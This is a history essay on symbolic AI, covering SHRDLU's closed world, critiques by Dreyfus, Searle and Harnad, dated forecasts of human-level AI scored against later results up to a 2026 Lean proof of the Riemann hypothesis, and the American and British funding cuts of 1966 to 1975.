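SHRDLU's table was a closed world, in which the program had complete information about every object and its position. When Winograd typed that five blocks had earlier stood to the left of the box, SHRDLU could answer that there had been only four, and name them. It could rule out a fifth because it had no record of one. In most of life, a missing record means only that nobody has entered the fact, as with the exemption for guide dogs in the licence program.

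Winograd saw the problem early. In the 1973 chapter he discusses the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". "It" is the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To tell which, a listener has to know that tools don't mend bottles, that nobody polishes a table that has just broken, and that spilt Coke damages a polished surface. A list of facts about tables would not obviously include these, and it is hard to say where the list should stop. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules for such cases covered only "the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

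Winograd had also written the word meanings by hand. The entry for "contain" distinguished a box that contains a pyramid from a stack that contains a cube, because the cube is part of the stack. Users could add some words. Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then built one. But this worked only because SHRDLU already had programs for stacks, cubes and pyramids. To talk about cooking, it would have needed new programs for pouring, burning and tasting.

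Ambiguity would have increased at the same time. If each of ten words in a sentence has three senses, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. In the blocks world most words had only one or two senses, and a quick check against the model ruled out most of the wrong readings. A wider subject adds more senses, and the program is less likely to have the facts it needs to choose between them.

Even in its own blocks world, SHRDLU was less capable than its famous dialogue suggests. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that there was "some probability" that the program would answer a different question if it was close enough to one in the dialogue. Nobody had tried to turn SHRDLU into something a stranger could use to move blocks around, because the pressure was to produce a good demonstration. Haigh reports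 that Winograd thought it was never robust enough to work reliably within its domain.

The programmer chose the questions in SHRDLU's printed dialogue, so the dialogue does not give a success rate. This weakens SHRDLU as evidence more than its narrow subject does. The Logic Theorist was a much simpler program, but its results are better evidence in this respect, because Whitehead and Russell had chosen the theorems. In his 1974 lectures, Winograd warned that people read their own ideas of understanding into the replies of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist and replied "Tell me more about your family" to any sentence that mentioned a mother. A good reply may therefore be little evidence of how the program produced it. SHRDLU did far more with a sentence than ELIZA did, but readers could not tell how much more from the printed dialogue.

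Winograd later left AI research for software design and the study of how people use computers. In the 1980s he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which rejected many of the assumptions behind his early work.

### The first-step fallacy

Haigh quotes Wooldridge's verdict that researchers expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to more general systems for understanding language, but that "this hope was not realized." Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article on this mistake, the "first-step fallacy" of assuming that success with a simple system is a first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the point in 1965 by comparing AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon, when he is closer to it but can't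 climb beyond the top of the tree.

Extrapolating from a small case is sometimes sound. Suppose a program sorts a thousand names correctly, using a method whose running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of names. The programmer can predict without running the program that it will also sort a million names, and that this will take about 2,000 times as long. The prediction is sound because the small case already contains everything that makes the large case hard, and the programmer knows how the running time grows.

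Chess met the first condition and, over time, the second. Newell and Simon noted that within ten or fifteen years chess programs had gone from merely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. They rightly expected further progress, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching deeper on faster hardware. Even the weakest program had been working on the whole problem, since the rules are the same for a beginner and a champion. But many early researchers also believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human thought, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. That inference failed because chess doesn't require everyday knowledge of the world.

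It would have been reasonable to expect SHRDLU's methods to work on a table with a few more blocks, but not in a kitchen. The microworld was manageable because it left out the open-ended background knowledge that makes ordinary language hard, so success there could not show that the same methods would cope with that knowledge. Human labour, rather than computing time, was also the resource that mattered, and nobody had measured how the amount needed grew from one subject to the next. Danny Hillis, who first visited the MIT lab in 1974 and joined it a few years later, found that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

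### Know-how, meaning and bodies

Dreyfus thought that symbolic AI would fail however many facts its programs were given. He set out his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, and expanded it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that a good chess player first sees that one part of the board matters and only then calculates a few lines, rather than starting by checking thousands of moves. In his view, everyday skills also depend on a sense of what is relevant, which comes from having a body and a life among other people. He denied that this background consists of facts. If a programmer wrote it down as facts and rules, the program would need more rules for when to apply the first ones, then rules for applying those, and so on.

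A defender of Newell and Simon can answer that people may follow rules they cannot state. The hypothesis requires only that a mind turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and introspection is a poor form of analysis. This is a fair reply about what minds are, but it concedes most of Dreyfus's practical point, because programmers cannot enter rules that nobody can state.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also thought that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. He acknowledged that he had fifty years of hindsight, and he did not explain his reasons in detail. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the symbolic methods of the time. The difference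 matters now because neural networks also run on digital computers. Shannon had been more careful in 1961, when he suggested, in remarks that Dreyfus cited, that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had an easily described job.

John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) argues that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. To people outside, the written answers look like those of a native speaker, but the person inside understands none of them. Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and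 would still understand no Chinese. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't challenge sufficiency as Newell and Simon defined it, because they asked for intelligent action and Searle accepts, for the sake of argument, that the room gives fluent answers.

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) challenges the hypothesis more directly. Harnad imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry would lead to more entries, never to the things the words name. He argued that symbols must at some point connect to things through the senses, and suggested neural networks to make the connection. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on robots at the Stanford Research Institute, replied to this line of criticism in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007). He pointed out that the hypothesis already assumes such a connection,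 because a symbol designates an object only if the system has access to that object.

Nilsson is right about the definition, but it excludes more than its defenders may have wanted. SHRDLU had no camera, and Winograd did not write it for a real robot. The symbol B1 gave the program access to a set of coordinates in the same computer's memory. SHRDLU seemed to be the best demonstration of designation, but it lacked the hard part, which is getting from light on a lens to "B1 is a red block".

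Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to do without a central model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he described robots built from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which linked sensors fairly directly to motors. One of them, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty drink cans. It sensed its surroundings instead of storing a map and keeping it up to date. Vernon and Furlong call the later move towards embodiment and interaction arguably a true paradigm shift.

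Herbert showed that a machine can act competently in a messy room without SHRDLU's kind of model. This does not refute the necessity claim, because that claim concerns general intelligence and Herbert only collected cans. Brooks expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add once a machine could move and react well, since those abilities had taken far longer to evolve than reasoning and language. He too was extrapolating from a first step, and his method did not produce human-level robots either.

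Nilsson concluded that none of these criticisms defeated the hypothesis, but he expected human-level AI to need a good deal of non-symbolic processing as well. He still treated symbols as important, but gave up most of the practical force of the claim that they are sufficient for intelligence.

### The hypothesis after large neural networks

Large language models have changed the debate mainly by supplying the rival that Newell and Simon could not find in 1975. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. It can explain the sentence about the Coke bottle even though no programmer entered any facts about furniture polish. Such models now handle so many subjects that the necessity claim is hard to defend on most readings.

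Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that a neural network runs on a computer, which is a symbol system, but this reading leaves the hypothesis almost empty. They can also look for symbols inside the network. Researchers do find patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, though these patterns need not meet Newell and Simon's other conditions, such as lasting until something changes them. A better argument is that a model working through a problem in text produces expressions, rereads them and revises them. If it writes a program and runs it, it is interpreting an expression in almost exactly Newell and Simon's sense.

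People on both sides now cite the same systems as evidence. In a lecture in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton contrasted the old view of intelligence as reasoning with symbolic rules and the view of it as learning in networks, and said that language models understand language in much the way people do. The same month, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural AI, argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated combining networks with symbols, because they did better when they could run code. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because Hinton's claim is about where the understanding comes from and Marcus's is about what makes the answers reliable.

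The combination of learned and symbolic methods is clearest in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a trained network to propose proof steps in Lean, a formal language, and a conventional symbolic program to check each step. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The designers of the Logic Theorist had to supply its heuristics, whereas AlphaProof learned its own by practising on millions of problems and follows rules written by people only when checking proofs.

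## Predictions of human-level AI and how to tell whether they came true

The people who wrote the early symbolic programs also predicted what computers would do next, and often gave a date. Their best-known forecasts are of human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. They also predicted specific achievements, such as a computer winning the world chess championship. Other forecasts from the same years were about practical uses, such as when an army or a company would find AI useful in practice.

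Predictions of specific feats are the easiest to check, since people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on who won a chess match. Predictions of human-level AI are harder to check because there is no accepted test for it. Usefulness can be measured in money or hours saved, but it doesn't establish human-level AI, since a program can save a company millions while doing only one narrow job.

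An early forecast of usefulness appears in a 1960 paper by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who soon afterwards ran ARPA's computing office. He reported that an Air Force study group expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was also mostly about usefulness. Of the dated forecasts he examined, only three from 1971 to 1992 are about human-level AI. Hans Moravec made two of them and David Waltz made the third, both by extrapolating the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's. The boom in expert systems therefore ended in a commercial disappointment rather than a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

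### The forecasts of 1957 to 1970

In 1957 Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, which he and Newell published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon cited examples including the Logic Theorist, a program that played a fair game of checkers, another that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned that successful programs were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years, based on these programs and the pace of research.

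The table gives these four and the main forecasts of human-level AI from the period. I.J. Good was a British mathematician and cryptologist.

| Forecast | Wording | Context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it" | The 1957 talk; due by 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Same talk; due by 1967 | October 2026 at the latest; 1996 on a generous reading |
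| Simon, 1957 | "music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Same talk; due by 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about programs | Same talk; due by 1967 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | A report; due 1972 to 1989, if it happened within a century at all | Missed |
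| Simon, 1960 | "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | An essay on how automation would change management; due by 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky was 33, and died in 2016 | Too vague to score, because of "may" |
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | "All this" includes machines that design better machines | Missed |
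| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | Good meant a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation", so roughly by the mid-1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | A revision of his earlier dates | Missed |

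Good's forecasts are the best constructed of these because he gave ranges and odds. His central guess also receded, from 20 years away in 1959 to 24 years away in 1970. In 1962 he reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce the ancestors of human beings and only about a million to produce human beings themselves. He concluded that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He put the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued from evolution in much the same way.

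Simon also forecast human-level AI in his talk. He expected the range of problems that machines could handle to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date by which to judge the forecast.

### Two quotations that mislead

People often quote Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" on its own. In the original, he then asks which jobs people will keep, and answers with comparative advantage, the economists' doctrine that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if somebody else could do it better.

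Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or dig 6 metres of ditch, while a person can write 3 reports or dig 2 metres. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to dig a metre it could write 10 reports, while the person could write only one and a half. If there are not enough machines for all the work, it makes sense to have the person dig. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough surroundings, such as driving an earth-mover, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

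Muehlhauser infers from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI. That reading seems too generous to Simon. As the example shows, people can have a comparative advantage in digging even if machines are better at everything, and Simon separated what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what people would do "economically". Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon expected "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Simon may still have meant only that somebody could build a machine for each job, which is a weaker claim than that one machine could do every job. Neither claim had come true by 1985.

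The context shows that Simon still expected people to have work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that Simon's 1960 predictions about how people and machines would divide the work hold up remarkably well. But Simon also expected scientists and executives to become a smaller part of the working population, and "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" a larger one. That prediction has not held up in rich countries, where the share of professionals and managers has grown since then.

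The other quotation is probably an invention. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

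Muehlhauser collected good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, recalled that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that the laboratory had been changing computers during Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also imagines the robot exploring the moon for months without instructions from earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

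Minsky still cannot be called a cautious forecaster, because he published the 1967 prediction himself. He later said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of McCarthy saying something like this is from 1977, and the earliest of Minsky agreeing is from 1981. By then everybody in the field knew that the early forecasts had failed, so either man may have remembered being more cautious than he was. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

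### When the feats came

No computer has ever been world chess champion, because only people can play for the title, but Simon's wording allowed for that. The prediction is usually considered to have come true in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. That was forty years after the talk and thirty after the deadline. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list, objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. The objection was reasonable for a few years, but in 2006 a program on an ordinary PC beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

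Some people who knew chess never believed the ten-year prediction. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the recollection of one who had read about Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and laughed at the prediction, "because I knew too much about chess". The recollection dates from long afterwards and gives the wrong year for the talk, but it fits the slow progress of chess programs that Newell and Simon later reported.

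When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on how "discover" and "important" are defined. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. However, people had come up with the conjecture, and it mattered mainly to specialists.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) provides a stronger case. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and for decades nobody improved on the exponent. Theorists therefore hypothesized that no method can have an exponent below 2, and used this to argue that many other problems in geometry and text processing must be hard as well. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest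 routes between all pairs of points in a network. Anthropic's model Claude discovered an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the steps, which is less than the new method's overhead would add. The theorem is important because many other results depended on the hypotheses. It also meets the condition that the computer "discover" something, since Claude found the algorithm after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. They then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in the formal language Lean.

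Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The importance of this result was not in doubt, because the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

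The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one that looks similar. Several proof checkers written by different programmers accepted it, and two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

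The proof is correct, so the only question for Simon's prediction is how much of the discovery to credit to the computer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the two ideas to combine and the setting to try them in, and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish. The 3SUM result fulfils the prediction more clearly, though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important theorem. Either way, the prediction came true 59 years late. Simon had a different sort of program in mind, but he had said only "a digital computer", so a connectionist program could fulfil the prediction.

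The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are harder to score. From the 1980s on, the composer David Cope's program EMI wrote pieces in the style of Bach and others that some audiences mistook for the composers' own work. But the prediction was about critics, and they disagreed about EMI. Psychological theorists adopted the vocabulary of information processing in the 1960s, but few of them wrote their theories as programs. That prediction was about how psychologists would choose to work, so better computers could not have made it come true.

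Simon was satisfied with all four predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, a philosopher asked him for the reference for his chess prediction. Simon supplied it and added that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about the direction of progress, since many people in 1957 thought that computers would never do such things. But he had said "within ten years" in all four predictions, and that date would have been a poor basis for planning.

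### The AI effect

Defenders of AI have another explanation for its poor record, the AI effect, in which people stop calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the first major history of the field, described critics responding to each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. McCarthy complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, heard the same from people in the AI companies of the 1980s. So many of those companies had failed that insiders no longer called a successful program AI.

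The effect does not account for the failed forecasts in the table. In 1967 the best chess program played like a modest club player, so the chess prediction had failed by its original standard. The effect does matter, however, in judging what machines achieved later.

A critic who gives a task less weight as a test of intelligence after a machine masters it may be changing the standard unfairly, or may have learned that the task needed less intelligence than people thought. The machine's other abilities help to distinguish the two cases. If a machine masters chess and can do nothing else, it is reasonable to conclude that chess did not require general intelligence.

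Deep Blue was such a machine. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives both sides of the argument. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win easily. After Kasparov lost, Seirawan wrote that computers "are really quite dumb" and that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, had won by brute calculation. He was right that the machine's skill was limited to chess.

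Simon and Toshinori Munakata denied that calculation explained Deep Blue's victory. The machine had to consider four or five continuations on average for each half-move (one player's turn), so looking one half-move further ahead took four or five times the work. Its speed had doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996, which was enough for only about half of one extra half-move. Yet it played visibly better, and they attributed this to chess knowledge, such as recognising kinds of position in which a bishop is worth more than usual. Simon had a stake in the question, and knowledge about bishops is of no use outside chess. But he and Munakata rightly noted that IBM, which had built the machine, avoided speaking of AI and talked about its parallel processor instead.

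Researchers also learned that a program can transcribe speech with little or no understanding of it. In the 1970s, many had expected that a program would have to understand a sentence to write it down, because so many phrases sound alike. Later programs mostly relied instead on statistics from large amounts of recorded speech and text to pick the most likely sequence of words. Such a program can transcribe a lawyer's argument but be unable to answer a question about it, so people had good reason to stop regarding dictation as a sign of intelligence.

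This defence is much weaker against today's models. The model that found the 3SUM algorithm is a general language model, so critics cannot object that it can do only one thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that over three decades the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A critic who agreed with this in 2020 and now dismisses the proof as mere symbol-shuffling has changed their standard.

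Few seem to have taken that view. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even hostile reactions did not dispute AI's ability. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that AI companies value the validity of a proof above understanding and accountability, and that no human can claim to understand this one. Mathematicians have long held proofs to this standard, and raised a similar complaint in 1976 against the proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer had checked many cases.

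### What the record supports

Simon, Minsky and Good were not typical. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, and published the answers the following year. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

- 27% expected it in 20 years or less, that is, by 1992;
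- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, so by 2022;
- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Only the largest group's answer has not turned out wrong. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. He does not seem to have asked how confident people were in their dates. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of this kind until 2005.

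The optimists are famous partly because they gave dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how fast the field would reach human level, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write on the subject. In 1963, for example, Shannon expected that the next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable advances in heuristic programming, but nothing spectacular from neural networks unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. This was a good forecast, but it rarely appears in lists of early predictions because it contains no date for human-level AI.

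In the best-known statistical study of such predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Their study, published in 2012, found that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI helps little in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because forecasters do well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive.

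The explanation is convincing, but the data come from too few people, too closely connected, to support a finding about forecasters in general. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, assembled the predictions. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts by individuals. Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only five were by the earliest AI scientists, and even those were hardly independent, since Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

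Expired forecasts are also a biased sample, and collecting more of them would not remove the bias. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, while forecasts that are too late cannot yet be identified. The expired forecasts would therefore suggest overoptimism even if forecasters erred equally in both directions.

Feats that have already happened don't have this problem, and predictions of them do err in both directions. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than the week before. According to Mowshowitz, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the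 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the proof came out. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still far from 2026.

The early record is good evidence against the forecasters' method, which was to extrapolate from a few working programs and the pace of recent research to dates for everything else. It doesn't show how to correct forecasts made in other ways. For example, someone who multiplied every predicted wait by four because of Simon's chess prediction would have been even more wrong about the Riemann hypothesis than Metaculus was.

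## Who paid for early AI, and the cuts of 1966 to 1975

The early forecasters worked in a few laboratories funded by public money, most of it from the American military. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, funders in the United States and Britain made four well-known cuts. Different people made these cuts, for different reasons and on evidence of very different quality. Historians dispute whether the cuts amount to a first AI winter.

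### Four laboratories

At MIT, Minsky thought a mind was made up of many different mechanisms, and that the way to find them was to write programs that did something new. Hackers did much of the programming. The word then meant people who programmed for the love of it, often through the night. One of them, Richard Greenblatt, wrote the first chess program to beat a person in a tournament, in 1967. This approach favored programs that made good demonstrations, and SHRDLU, with its polished dialogue, was typical.

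In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy said the whole field had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper announcing it, often without coherently explaining how the program works. At Stanford he wanted programs to store their knowledge as sentences in logic. In a 1959 proposal he imagined a program given the facts that it is at a desk, that the desk and a car are at home, and that cars can go to airports. When asked to get to the airport, the program would deduce that it should walk to the car and drive. People could then teach it by adding a sentence, without rewriting its procedures.

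AI at Carnegie Mellon grew out of a business school where Simon studied how managers make decisions. He and Newell continued to judge programs, as they had GPS, by how closely the steps matched a person's, so they were less interested in faster methods that no person would use.

The main British centre was Edinburgh. Its founder, Donald Michie, had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war and then become a geneticist. In the early 1960s he built a machine out of about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and contained coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose the machine's next move, then added beads of that colour if the machine won and took some away if it lost. By 1973 Edinburgh had a robot, FREDDY, that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together. *What is science for?* (Agar,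 2020) quotes the historian James Fleck, who described Michie's way of running large projects as "rather swashbuckling" and found that the group's publicity and light teaching load made enemies in other departments.

### How ARPA gave out money

When Minsky and McCarthy started at MIT, the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In return, they supervised some of his mathematics students. IBM had also supported some of the first AI work, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for the field.

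ARPA greatly expanded AI research after it opened its computing office in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider. Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Each year's AI share was roughly a hundred times the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for the Dartmouth summer. Stanford got a bigger computer and five large team projects from 1965 on. Newell later said that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings".

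Licklider and his successors chose researchers they trusted and left them alone. They did not hold formal competitions in which outside scientists judged proposals, and they asked researchers to promise few results. Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist who worked on ARPA's network, recalled in Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik!* that the office backed long-term, high-risk work and let investigators run it "as they saw fit". Licklider told his superiors that AI was a key to better military command and control systems. That category was so broad that for ten to fifteen years McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their work as free of any immediate application.

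This arrangement paid for things that a cautious committee would probably have refused, such as large computers for a few dozen people and years of work on programming languages. It also paid to train the graduate students who later staffed other departments. But it left the field with hardly any other source of money. According to the National Research Council, federal agencies provided the vast majority of research funds for computing at universities, and most of the money for AI came from ARPA. A change of mind in one office could therefore affect every major American laboratory at once. Because nobody had written down what the laboratories were supposed to achieve, they had no agreed results to point to when officials began to ask.

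### Machine translation, 1966

The first large cut was to machine translation, a neighbouring field. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The project's leader said that practical translation might be three to five years away. Over the next decade the American government, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work.

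The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained in 1960 why progress had slowed. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, the word "pen" in "The box was in the pen" must mean a playpen. A translator has to know this, because another language will probably have different words for a playpen and a writing pen. As with Winograd's bottle of Coke, the answer depends on everyday knowledge, in this case the sizes of toy boxes and writing pens. Bar-Hillel saw no prospect of putting all such facts into a machine.

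In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation. The academy set up the seven-member Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had run translation projects. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that the government had no shortage of human translators. It concluded that useful machine translation was not in sight, and recommended funding linguistics as a science and computer aids for translators instead.

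Most American translation research stopped for a decade or more, though the Air Force installed a new system, Systran, in 1970. This cut had the best evidence of the four. The sponsors had paid for a product, and people who knew the subject had compared it with the alternative. Michie had reason to resent outside reviews, but in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) he accepted that the researchers could at least trust that the committee had not acted lightly.

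The committee's test was less suited to judging what the work had taught people. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, agreed in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that machine translation had failed as technology, but not that it was intellectually negligible. Its researchers had learned early on that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. AI researchers were presenting this as a recent insight, but Needham had first met the idea sixteen years before.

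### The Mansfield Amendment

The second cut began with a law about military research in general. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, during the Vietnam War as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on 19 November 1969. Many histories wrongly date the amendment to 1973. It barred the Defense Department from spending money on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It covered only funds authorised by that act, which were for fiscal year 1970.

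A year later Congress replaced this test with a much weaker one that also applied to money from any act. Under section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), a project needed only to have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship" to a military function. The next section stated Congress's opinion that the National Science Foundation should provide a larger share of support for basic research, but it provided no money for this.

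The law affected AI more as a warning than through its wording. Officials who expected questions from Congress wanted projects they could defend, and managers inside the agency also came to prefer results they could schedule. The wording mattered less because Licklider had been claiming a potential relationship to command and control since the early 1960s, and any Secretary of Defense who wanted to keep paying for AI could have agreed with him.

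Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes the change from the researchers' side. One Stanford proposal was full of good ideas but had no milestones, and its writers had to restructure it completely to add them. Les Earnest, who helped run the Stanford laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." When Licklider returned to run the computing office in 1974, the agency, now called DARPA, wanted relevance and products, and he failed to get money for a programme of his own.

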